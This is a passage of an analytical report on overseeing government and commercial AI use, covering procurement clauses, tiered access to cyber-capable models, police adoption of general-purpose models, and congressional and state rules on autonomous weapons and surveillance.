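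The clause gives the government useful rights as a buyer. An agency can run its own automated assessments of a model and suspend the model's use at any time. The supplier has seven days to report a material change that weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful, and 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause. If the government ends a contract for cause, the supplier owes at most 25 percent of the affected order's value toward the cost of removing the system.

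A buyer can also misuse such rights. The government may test for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, says in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) that she does not know exactly what that means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital-rights group, thinks the clause leaves officials a little room to coerce a supplier, though much less than the earlier drafts did.

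The clause does much less to help anyone check on the agency. The March draft required "eyes off" handling, under which a supplier's staff could read government data only when strictly necessary, and the June draft kept limits on human access. The final version also defines "government usage context", which covers records that reveal how the government works. There is good reason for this secrecy, because prompts could expose an investigation. But a supplier that cannot read the prompts will struggle to tell whether an agency is following the supplier's usage policy. The agency keeps the detailed records, so enforcing a limit on its conduct requires someone outside the agency with a right to inspect them.

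### What a better contract would require

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argues that procurement can turn general principles into requirements that a buyer can test. In the report's view, a military should ask whether it needs AI for the task before inviting bids. It should then tell suppliers publicly what error rates it will accept, what documents it expects and how it will test the product. Suppliers could then design for these requirements from the start instead of making expensive changes later.

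Such requirements take more work than they may seem to. Suppose a contract says that a model may wrongly refuse at most 1 in 1,000 lawful requests. If testers send n lawful requests and the model refuses none of them, they can be 95 percent confident that it meets the standard once

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which requires about 3,000 requests. The requests also have to resemble those that officials will really make, and the testers need to repeat the work for each new version. GSA's March draft asked suppliers to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 15 days with a minor update before it replaced the old model, and 30 days with a major one. That is enough time to run 3,000 automated prompts, but probably not to have experts examine thousands of answers about targeting.

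Goussac and Boulanin warn buyers not to rely on a supplier's assurances. They want militaries to keep their own testing staff or hire trusted outside evaluators, though they accept that testing a machine learning system only partly reveals how it may fail. In November 2025, Britain's defence ministry began piloting the AI Model Arena, which compares models on its own benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI called for standard contract language on independent testing and performance monitoring. Goussac and Boulanin say it is unclear how the Pentagon will apply such guidance on its newer, much shorter timetables.

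A contract can also separate required features from desirable ones. In the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, proposes that buyers exclude any product that fails verifiable criteria drawn from the laws of war, and give bids extra points for qualities such as traceability and auditability. Allenhöfer would also require the supplier to accept a new legal review, and to make any changes it requires, whenever an update alters the system beyond a set threshold. This suits AI better than a single review at purchase, because a supplier may replace a model several times during a contract.

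For surveillance, the most useful contract terms would require records of how the system is used. GSA's March draft required systems to summarise their intermediate steps and cite the sources of the data they retrieved. An agency's log could also record which case each search belonged to, how the agency obtained the data, and whether the answer named Americans. An auditor reading this log could find the 400 profiles in the smuggling example, whatever the analyst intended.

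Contracts would also need to define reportable incidents more broadly. GSA's drafts gave suppliers 72 hours to report security incidents and required them to preserve the relevant logs for 90 days. These duties are designed for events such as data breaches. An agency's use of a working system to profile protesters is not a security incident, so the contract would have to list unauthorised profiling as reportable and specify who receives the report.

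None of these terms helps much if officials can waive them. Hegseth's memo treats testing and contracting procedures as possible obstacles to speed, and the Barrier Removal Board can waive them unless a statute requires them. Officials are most likely to request a waiver and to miss a fault when they are in a hurry. Requiring a written reason, an expiry date and notice to somebody outside the programme would at least make each waiver visible.

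Checks do not have to delay every purchase. Ukraine's Brave1 marketplace lets military units buy directly from a catalogue of more than 1,000 products. Each product must first pass a legal and ethical review, according to reports that Goussac and Boulanin cite. Few details of the review are public, so it is hard to judge how thorough it is, but it makes sense to review each product once, before anyone needs it urgently.

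Enforcing these contracts requires enough staff who understand what they are buying. Goussac and Boulanin list a shortage of skilled staff among the main difficulties of buying military AI, and retirements, buyouts and layoffs have reduced the Pentagon's procurement workforce. An official who cannot interpret test results will probably accept the supplier's summary of them, even if the contract grants strong testing rights.

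### Early influence and its limits

Allenhöfer favors procurement mainly because it comes early. Engineers choose the training data, the software architecture and the means of human control while designing a system, and those decisions are expensive to reverse. A buyer that states its requirements before awarding a contract can influence these choices. If several large governments set similar requirements, manufacturers might build them into everything they sell, much as companies follow European Union rules in other markets. Governments can also start now, without a treaty or a new law.

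This is persuasive for a drone that a company builds to order, but less so for a general-purpose model, which the developer has usually trained for millions of other customers before the government buys it. Hegseth's 30-day target for putting new models into use leaves no time to influence their design. The government can still decide how the model is deployed, including its logs, access rules and test schedule.

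A government can sometimes also get a special version of a model, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov. But the clearest recent example of a buyer trying to change a model's behaviour is the Pentagon's request for minimal refusal rates. Procurement gives a government influence over a model's safeguards, which it can use to weaken them.

General-purpose models also make it difficult to decide which purchases need scrutiny. Goussac and Boulanin's report covers AI for military operations but not support work such as logistics and personnel, which raises fewer legal concerns. This division worked well enough for older software, but if a department buys a model for office work and later uses it to analyse intelligence, no procurement official would have reason to review the new use.

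Tillipman argues that even good contracts cannot replace public law. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and they can change it in private, whereas a statute is debated openly and binds everyone it covers until the legislature changes it. The public learned of OpenAI's March amendment because Altman posted an internal memo on X. The government also acts on its own interpretation of the legal terms in these agreements, and a supplier that disagrees may wait months or years for a ruling. Since the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, other companies have had good reason not to press for limits.

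Allenhöfer does not really dispute this. She calls procurement a complement to regulation, useful in the interim and, in the long run, for details too fine for a general law. The disagreement is more about how much to expect from contracts in the meantime, and the answer probably differs between Anthropic's two bans. The Pentagon has its own reasons to want autonomous weapons that do not attack the wrong target, and therefore to write strict test requirements and enforce them. But the people who need protection from surveillance are not parties to the contract and usually cannot read it. They have to rely on the supplier to enforce it, and the supplier may not see the prompts and would be complaining about one of its largest customers.

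## Control over access and monitoring after deployment

A supplier that can do little to enforce a contract can still choose who uses its model and monitor how they use it. Under tiered access, a developer gives stronger or less restricted models only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. These checks give the developer facts that a request does not contain, and a passport or business registration is much harder to fake than a claim in a prompt.

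Suppose a developer receives 10,000 requests for exploits in a day, 100 of them from criminals. It then opens a programme for vetted users, and 8,000 of the honest requests move there, along with 10 of the criminal ones. Only about 1 in 800 requests from vetted users is criminal, so the developer can answer nearly all of them. Among everyone else, the criminal share rises from 1 percent to 4.5 percent (90 of 1,990), and refusing all their requests turns away 1,900 honest ones instead of 9,900. But the criminals who got into the programme now have a less restricted model, so the developer also has to supervise approved users.

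### How the programmes work

In April 2025, OpenAI began asking for identity documents from organisations that use its models through their own software. The analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that this verified the organisation but not its individual users. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak. It has two tiers, Blue for most defenders and Red for more sensitive work, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program*.

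Anthropic first controlled access to its Mythos model by choosing the users itself. In April 2026 it limited the model to a handful of large technology firms, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, so that they could look for weaknesses in their own products (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks*, 2026). In June it added 150 organisations in 15 countries, for a total of about 200 (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people, so it was selecting organisations by how much damage an attack on them would do.

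Since October, security workers have been able to apply for Mythos themselves. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | User limit | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
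| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An organisation submits one application, which describes what its team does and how it will use the model. Anthropic then verifies the applicant. Individuals show a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Red Team applicants also need evidence of their work. A testing firm can show, for example, a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a recent flaw. A smaller firm with no such proof must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ two certified testers, and supply a client reference or similar document. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government.

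On most business accounts, approval takes effect only when an administrator assigns the access to particular staff. On Anthropic's developer platform, an organisation that exceeds its user limit loses the access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. OpenAI also leaves its reduced refusals off by default, and users of its coding app switch them on when they need them. Its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red access, and the specialised GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval. Some activities remain forbidden at every level. Anthropic's list includes extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

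Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, but some organisations with an existing exemption can use the programme internally without retention. OpenAI handles retention separately from approval. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI requires customers to report any material change to what they said in their application, and it can suspend them without a refund. Customers must also cover OpenAI's losses if a third party makes a claim over misuse of their credentials, which gives them a financial reason to supervise their own staff. Government bodies are exempt if the law prevents them from agreeing to cover these losses.

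These programmes check identity much more thoroughly than purpose. An in-house team that wants Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but the published requirements don't include sending those approvals to Anthropic. A dishonest employee could still use the model against a system the employer has no permission to test.

According to mythos.one's unofficial guide *How to Use Claude Mythos*, vetted life sciences researchers can also get the less restricted Mythos 5.1. But purpose is harder to document in biology than in cybersecurity. The owner of a computer network can consent to a test attack, but no one has an equivalent right to consent to research on a virus. A developer therefore has to rely on the researcher's institution and its safety procedures. A mistaken approval could also do far more harm.

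OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak by September 2026. This shows that vetting can work on a fairly large scale, but the figures do not measure how many applicants OpenAI wrongly rejected or how often approved users broke the rules.

### Providing results without the model

A developer can also give people a model's results without letting them prompt it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model. Anthropic's partners therefore build products that run Mythos in the background for one defined task. A customer of a repair tool might receive suggested patches but have no way to ask for an exploit.

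The access rules follow the same reasoning. Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose staff use Claude on a client's behalf and deliver only finished work they have reviewed. It also accepts defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model freely.

This greatly limits what an attacker can do, though they can still learn from a patch where the flaw was. It works best when the finished product is much less dangerous than the model's other possible outputs. It would not help with record-linking, because the finished profiles are themselves dangerous.

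### Anthropic's pause on general release

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The pause pushed back some launches and is separate from the six-week training delay in Johnson's headline. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

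The release pause shows how much a developer's deployment decisions can depend on limits in the model. A general release reaches people whom nobody has vetted, so preventing misuse depends mostly on the classifiers. If they aren't good enough, a developer can wait or restrict the model to vetted users. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. The pause supports this view in part, but it also shows that the safeguards were not sufficient by themselves, because managers had to be willing to delay a product and lose revenue.

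Anthropic set the standard, judged that its classifiers fell short, and will decide when they are good enough. Johnson reports that the company has given outside evaluators, including METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, "employee-like access" to its models. The evaluators might be able to challenge a premature release, but they can't prevent one. Competitors can release comparable models in the meantime.

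### Monitoring across accounts and over time

Verification makes monitoring more useful, because a banned user can't rejoin a vetted programme without a second identity that passes the checks. A verified name also helps a developer connect one person's requests across several accounts, although it won't expose colleagues who divide up a prohibited task and each use their own account.

Investigators can also compare a customer's later behaviour with its application. If a company said it would analyse malware and its account is later used to probe foreign power stations, the developer has good reason to ask questions, even if another customer could legitimately make the same requests. These comparisons only work if the developer keeps records for long enough, because someone who makes one suspicious request a month will look harmless in any single week.

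The developer also needs access to the records, and that access depends on where the model runs. Customers who use Anthropic's programme through Google Cloud's agent platform must turn on data sharing with Anthropic. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the programme requires Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which was not yet generally available when Anthropic published the rules. This system will let eligible organisations keep the stored data in cloud infrastructure they control. That protects confidential work, but Anthropic's ability to investigate may then depend on which data it can still read.

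### Objections to private gatekeeping

Tiered access requires users to give up some privacy. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI's identity checks for individuals include a government ID. The prompts that a developer stores may be more sensitive than the ID. A security tester's conversations could contain a complete list of a client's unfixed vulnerabilities, so anyone who stole the logs would learn where to attack. Developers can reduce this risk by limiting who can read the logs and deleting them sooner, but earlier deletion makes it harder to detect misuse that is spread over a long period.

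The rules also favour established organisations. Individuals can't apply for the higher tier of either company's programme. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved three hours later. Based on early participants, the newsletter suggests that Anthropic looks for published work tied to a known organisation. Such work is sensible evidence of honest intent, but a capable newcomer won't have it. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for small utilities, local governments and similar defenders. This helps with the cost, but applicants must still meet the eligibility rules.

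Foreign users face further obstacles. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and the US government takes part in Anthropic's reviews for its highest tier. If the government repeated its June order against foreign nationals, a developer that had collected passports could block them without cutting off Americans. Hospitals and banks in other countries could then lose a tool they had come to depend on.

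Thieves can also steal an approved user's credentials. Individual members of Daybreak must now sign in with a physical security key, which is much harder to steal remotely than a password. At least every seven days, Anthropic requires participants to replace the digital keys that connect software to its models, and it will stop accepting such keys for Defense Access on December 15. These measures do little against an insider. Verification can also fail. OpenAI had to remove some individuals from Daybreak Blue after finding a technical fault in its process.

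The danger grows with the programme. If each approved organisation had a 0.1 percent chance of losing control of its access in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one loss would be

1 − 0.999ⁿ

for n organisations. That is about 18 percent for 200 organisations and 86 percent for 2,000. The real rate is unknown, but a large programme should assume that some of its trusted accounts will end up in the wrong hands. OpenAI accepts that its checks won't prevent all misuse, and combines them with its other safeguards.

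The objection about power is harder to answer. One of OpenAI's criteria is an applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is very vague. If an individual fails verification, OpenAI's support staff cannot override the result or give details of the checks. A company could use this discretion to favour its customers or to keep a powerful tool from a competitor. Government licensing would have its own problems, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests. At a minimum, developers could publish specific criteria, give reasons for rejections and let someone outside the approval team hear appeals. Anthropic's detailed evidence lists already partly do the first.

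OpenAI says Daybreak's users include law-enforcement organisations. The company's checks can confirm that an applicant is a real police force, but with most forces, the main concern is how they use a model once they have it.

### When the deployer has to do the monitoring

When a model runs on a customer's own network or a classified one, the developer may be unable to see any of its use, as with Claude Gov. Without records, a developer cannot compare customers' behaviour, notice a gradual change or close an account in response. It also cannot improve a filter as soon as somebody finds a way around it. OpenAI's cloud deployment for the Pentagon is a partial exception. In other such deployments, the only remaining controls are the model's training and whatever the deployer does.

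The deployer knows far more about each use, but *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, July 2026) gives reasons to doubt that the deployer will use this information well. The paper examines policing, mainly in the UK. Its argument is based on published research rather than an audit of particular forces, and it deals more with mistakes than with deliberate misuse.

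To build a task-specific tool, such as one that estimates whether someone will reoffend, developers first had to define exactly what it should predict. They trained it on past cases with known outcomes, so they could count its errors and compare error rates between ethnic groups. They could also change one input at a time to find out what was driving a score. The tool produced only a score, so it was fairly clear where its contribution ended and an officer's responsibility began. Developers had to do much of this work just to make the tool function, even if they weren't thinking about safety.

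The work was also slow and expensive, so there were few enough tools for regulators and auditors to keep up with. Findings about one force's tool were useful to other forces with the same task. Relins and Birks acknowledge that some of these tools still did harm, but argue that the process of building them made faults easier to find.

With a general-purpose model, a force can skip all this and write a prompt. It might ask for summaries of witness statements, for example. Nobody has defined a correct summary, and one can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. A model might describe one group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed", and counting errors would not reveal this bias. The model can also give a convincing reason for whatever it has written, but in experiments that Relins and Birks cite, such reasons often did not reflect what determined the answer.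 A force can still investigate these problems, but it no longer has to do so before using the tool.

Police guidance usually recommends expert evaluation and human review. Relins and Birks think neither is adequate. Experts have no agreed criteria or body of findings for most of these new tasks. An officer who checks a summary properly has to read the original statements, which is the work the model was supposed to save. Restricting close scrutiny to high-stakes uses doesn't solve the problem, because a supervisor may later rely on a routine incident summary when deciding whether to act on a concern about a child.

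They go too far in treating careful review and time savings as incompatible. Checking a summary can take less time than writing one, especially if each claim links to a line in the original, although omissions would still be hard to spot. A force could also test the model on closed cases. Suppose officers marked the essential facts in 150 old statements, and the model tended to miss one of these facts in 2 percent of its summaries. The chance that the test would reveal at least one such failure is

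1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95 percent

Officers might disagree about which facts are essential, but settling that would help define the task. Relins and Birks are still right that nothing about the technology requires a police force to run such a test.

Skipping this step also makes prohibited use harder to notice. If a force never recorded that it had adopted a model for witness summaries, it is hard to show that an officer exceeded the approved use by linking protesters' travel records. A force could restore some of the missing discipline by borrowing from the cybersecurity programmes. It could approve each task separately, give access only to the officers who do that task, and name a person to authorise any new use. A narrow interface like the one on Anthropic's patching products would also help, but it would not make the output reliable. Relins and Birks insist that a tool built on a general-purpose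 model should count as general-purpose however narrow it looks.

That is part of the first of their four recommendations, that police guidance should specify which of its rules apply to task-specific AI and which to general-purpose AI. They also want forces to prefer a task-specific tool wherever they can build one, and to document why when they cannot. The third recommendation is to pause operational use of general-purpose models in policing until researchers have developed tests for particular police tasks and gathered enough results. The fourth is for an independent body to do this research, decide which uses may go ahead, and suspend an approval if a new version of the model makes the old evidence unreliable.

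The pause is the most debatable of these. Relins and Birks themselves say that each deployment must generate its own evidence under operational conditions, and a force cannot gather that evidence if it may not deploy. Trials on closed cases would provide some of it, but they would not show how tired officers treat a fluent summary at the end of a shift. Many public-sector workers have taken up these tools on their own initiative, so a formal pause might lead some of them to hide their use. A limited trial with full logging and outside evaluators could be a better way to learn, at least for tasks where officers can correct a mistake before it affects anyone.

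The case for an independent body is stronger because the deployer has reasons not to examine a system closely. A UK government review put the unrealised savings from fully digitising public services at over £45 billion a year, and police forces are under pressure to deliver their share of those savings. Suppliers want to sell their systems, and a force that has already paid for one will be reluctant to find it unfit. Relins and Birks therefore want the body to be independent of suppliers, the police and the parts of government that have promised the savings. The body would also have to publish its methods and findings, since it might otherwise become the only organisation able to judge its own work.

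## Laws, auditors and courts as overseers

Relins and Birks want an independent body to decide how police forces may use general-purpose models. Such an overseer could be a regulator, an auditor, a committee of Congress or a court. To keep people from putting a model to a prohibited use, it needs five things:

1. a defined prohibition, so that everyone can tell in advance what is forbidden
2. access to records of how people used the model
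3. the technical skill to interpret those records and test the model
4. independence from the people it checks
5. the power to stop a use

Suppose again that an agency profiles protesters from purchased phone records. An inspector can object only if a rule forbids the work, and can discover it only if the agency keeps a log and hands it over, and the inspector knows how to search it. If the inspector's career depends on the official who ordered the profiles, the finding may never be reported outside the agency. And if the inspector can only write a report, the agency can keep profiling people while lawyers argue about the finding. Meeting one of these conditions well does little to make up for missing another, because even the most independent judge can do nothing about a search that nobody recorded.

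### The Pentagon's own rule on autonomous weapons

The US military's main rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, an internal policy whose current version dates from January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service on what this phrase means. Sayler explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, but need not control it manually, so it can then operate by itself. The directive therefore allows some weapons of the kind Anthropic refused to support.

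Three senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs a second approval before the military deploys it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. Any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the process for an "urgent military need".

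Congress has gradually obtained more information about how the department applies the directive. Under laws passed for the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, the department must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The 2026 law also requires it to notify the committees in writing within 30 days of granting a waiver. The department must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long the waiver will last. The notice must be unclassified, though the department can add a classified annex.

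The directive gives its reviewers real power, because a weapon normally cannot go ahead without their approval. But its central phrase is vague, and the department that wants the weapon also reviews it, grants the waivers and can rewrite the policy. Congress is more independent, but it may learn of a waiver a month after it is granted, and the military could already have used the weapon by then.

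### What the Senate committee adopted in June 2026

A statute would be harder for the department to change. The most likely vehicle is the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress almost always passes. Kraus (2026) observes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT's release has happened through the NDAA.

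The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for the 2027 fiscal year on June 10, 2026, about three months after Anthropic sued the government. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the AI provisions, which the committee's Republican majority accepted, largely follow a bill that Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed had introduced two days earlier. The framework's opening policy is to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable", with appropriate human oversight.

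The committee's bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), keeps the directive's phrase about human judgment and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It sorts weapons into two "levels of human judgment". At Level 1, a failure would pose little or no risk to human life, and at Level 2 the risk would be moderate to high. The levels rate how dangerous a failure would be but do not specify how much a person has to decide.

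The required features are more concrete. Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, end its use of force, and take manual control if an enemy jams or deceives it. They must receive enough information about its status and "decision logic" to understand what it is doing. The military must keep records of the data behind each choice of target, the system's logic and the operators' actions, so that investigators can review an attack. Operators must practise identifying targets by hand, in case the system fails, and must be able to report concerns about a weapon without fear of reprisal.

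However, the department has to provide the features on this list only "to the maximum extent practicable", and several of them only "when appropriate given system design". If a company builds a drone that continues its mission after jamming cuts its radio link, the company could argue that a remote off switch is not appropriate for that design. Another passage of the bill requires operators to keep a means of shutting down a system that behaves in unintended or illegal ways, with no such qualification. A reviewer would have to decide which passage applies. As a partial substitute for the off switch, the bill requires reviewers to verify that a weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions.

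The records could be very useful for the second of the five conditions, because an investigator could compare the target the software proposed with what the operator could see and how long the operator took to approve it. A language model's "decision logic" is harder to record because its stated reasons are unreliable, so the raw inputs and the operator's actions would be better evidence.

The committee also wanted a repository of incidents, covering system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Serious accidents should be rare, and testers can learn more from fifty cases in which an operator stopped a bad attack than from one attack that went ahead. A separate section says the secretary must notify the armed services committees of both chambers within seven days if a large AI contractor reports that somebody has stolen, manipulated or misused a model, or if the department discovers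 such an incident itself.

The clearest prohibition bars the department from using AI for the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, unless another statute provides otherwise. The ban covers a single decision that very few people can make, so a violation would be fairly easy to detect. It does not cover using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban in a separate bill. It also does not stop a president from relying on a model's analysis of whether an attack is under way.

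Some weapons are exempt from the reviews, including mines, munitions that steer themselves to a target a person has individually chosen, and human-supervised weapons that stop sudden or massed attacks by firing at materiel such as incoming missiles. The committee's version drops a broader exception that was in the original Coons–Reed bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. That exception would have covered weapons without continuous human monitoring if the secretary found them safer than supervised ones and no defence committee objected within 30 days. The committee also removed a provision that let an under secretary waive an updated legal review during a conflict.

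None of this was law in early December. On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on its June bill and the version the House passed in July. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that both chambers released versions that day. Negotiators can rewrite or drop a committee's provisions, so the June text shows what the committee adopted but may differ from what Congress enacts.

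### Weaker terms on surveillance

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) described the committee's draft as banning the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The bill contains those verbs, but its qualifications make the ban much narrower than the verbs alone suggest.

Coons and Reed proposed to forbid monitoring or profiling people in the United States without a warrant based on probable cause of a crime. The committee deleted the warrant requirement. Its version covers monitoring and profiling, as well as the collection or analysis of information "not otherwise permissible under the Constitution", "regardless of the origin of the data used". It exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". The Coons–Reed bill had the same exemption, which might have weakened its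 warrant requirement, but it would still have given a judge a clear role before some searches.

The phrase about the origin of the data appears to make the source irrelevant, which could have helped people whose phone records an agency had bought. But an agency that profiles protesters could still argue that the Constitution permits the analysis, or that existing law allowed it to buy and search the records. The ban would then add little to the law that Anthropic considered inadequate. The Arms Control Association also found the committee's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in other Democratic senators' proposals.

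The committee also changed "continuous and rigorous human oversight" to "appropriate human oversight" in the bill's statement of policy. This may matter less than the deleted warrant, but it gives officials more room to decide how closely people must supervise a system.

If an AI capability uses records protected by the Privacy Act of 1974, it counts as Level 2, and the Pentagon's director for privacy, civil liberties and transparency must assess its effects on privacy. An overseer could use that assessment, but the provision does not let the director block the system. The Privacy Act also generally covers records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or another identifier, so an agency might argue that the act does not protect some purchased data.

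An awkwardly drafted exception could weaken even this. The list of exempt "autonomous weapon systems" includes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The entry makes little sense if read literally, but a department lawyer could use it to argue that a record-linking agent needs neither a review nor a privacy assessment. The surveillance ban would still apply, because the exceptions do not cover it.

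### Who would do the checking

The committee's bill gives much of the technical work to the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation. This office would have to ensure that each covered system works as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt to it. Its tasks would include looking for unanticipated behaviour, testing resistance to cyberattack, and checking that later software changes have not damaged critical safety features. In its budget request the same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds.

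A testing office with a third of its budget could not do all this well. It would probably test fewer systems or rely more on manufacturers' results. Congress can refuse the cut. The December bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a section on the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. But Congress sets the office's spending through separate appropriations laws.

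The choice of reviewer is also a problem. The committee's text reduces the number of people who must agree, although the Arms Control Association describes it as writing the existing review process into law. Under the directive, three senior officials approve a weapon at each stage. Under the bill, the under secretary for research and engineering, or anyone else the secretary designates, does both reviews and only has to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The under secretary in June 2026 was Emil Michael, who had assessed Anthropic as a security risk while negotiating a contract with it. Whether or not that assessment was sound, letting the secretary choose the reviewer does not make the review independent. The department could keep its three-person reviews as policy, but the statute would not require them.

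Each approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". That may suit a missile, whose design changes slowly, but a supplier may replace the language model inside a planning system several times in three years. Two versions can look alike to users while failing on different cases. The bill requires further testing of such changes, but only at the testing director's discretion.

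Earlier attempts at oversight inside the Pentagon suggest how a well-meant requirement can become ineffective. The 2026 law required the department to set up a steering committee of senior officials to prepare for much more advanced AI. The committee's report is due on January 31, 2027, but by the end of June 2026 no public document showed whether the department had met the April deadline for setting it up. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months, but they think it could still be valuable if its members or Congress take a sustained interest. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Defense Secretary Hegseth for a briefing on it.

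The same law created a team to develop a standard method for assessing the AI models the department uses. The team has until June 2027 to produce the method and until January 2028 to assess the department's major systems, although developers release new frontier models many times a year. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it annually. That threshold keeps the work manageable, but a model that chooses targets or searches intelligence files might have only a few dozen users. Basumallik and colleagues therefore want Congress to ask how the department will assess systems that don't count as major.

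Congress has the independence that these bodies lack, and it controls the money. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both chambers' versions of the bill as efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, and notes that the Senate's version restricts officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Two sections of the committee's bill limit travel funds for the under secretary for research and engineering. Withholding travel money puts pressure on a particular official without taking equipment away from soldiers. But it is too indirect to stop a particular search or attack, and committee members have too little time to read logs.

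### State laws and the White House accord

Most American rules on civilian AI apply to the companies that develop the largest models. None of the rules in the table governs what individual users do, which falls mostly under ordinary criminal law.

| Rule | Whom it governs | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
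| New York's RAISE Act | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers | Undergo annual independent audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | The companies that signed it | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | Voluntary, with a deadline of December 31 |
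| EU AI Act | Developers and deployers | Duties that depend on the use, with some uses banned | Applies in stages, with military use exempt |

The New York and California laws mostly require disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. That is a small sum for a company with over $500 million in revenue, but a public finding that a developer hid an accident could cost it much more in lost customers. The laws also give regulators records they would not otherwise have. Basumallik and colleagues compare this approach with the Pentagon's assessment team, because in both cases legislators required a framework without setting the performance level a model must reach. They see some sense in this, because a threshold written into a statute could soon be out of date and hard to change. But a developer can comply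 by publishing a weak framework and following it.

These laws would do little to protect the protesters from unlawful profiling. California's law covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of harming more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A set of unlawful profiles would not normally qualify, and the agency that compiled them is not a developer. The laws are better suited to biological weapons and large cyberattacks, where the developer's safeguards matter more.

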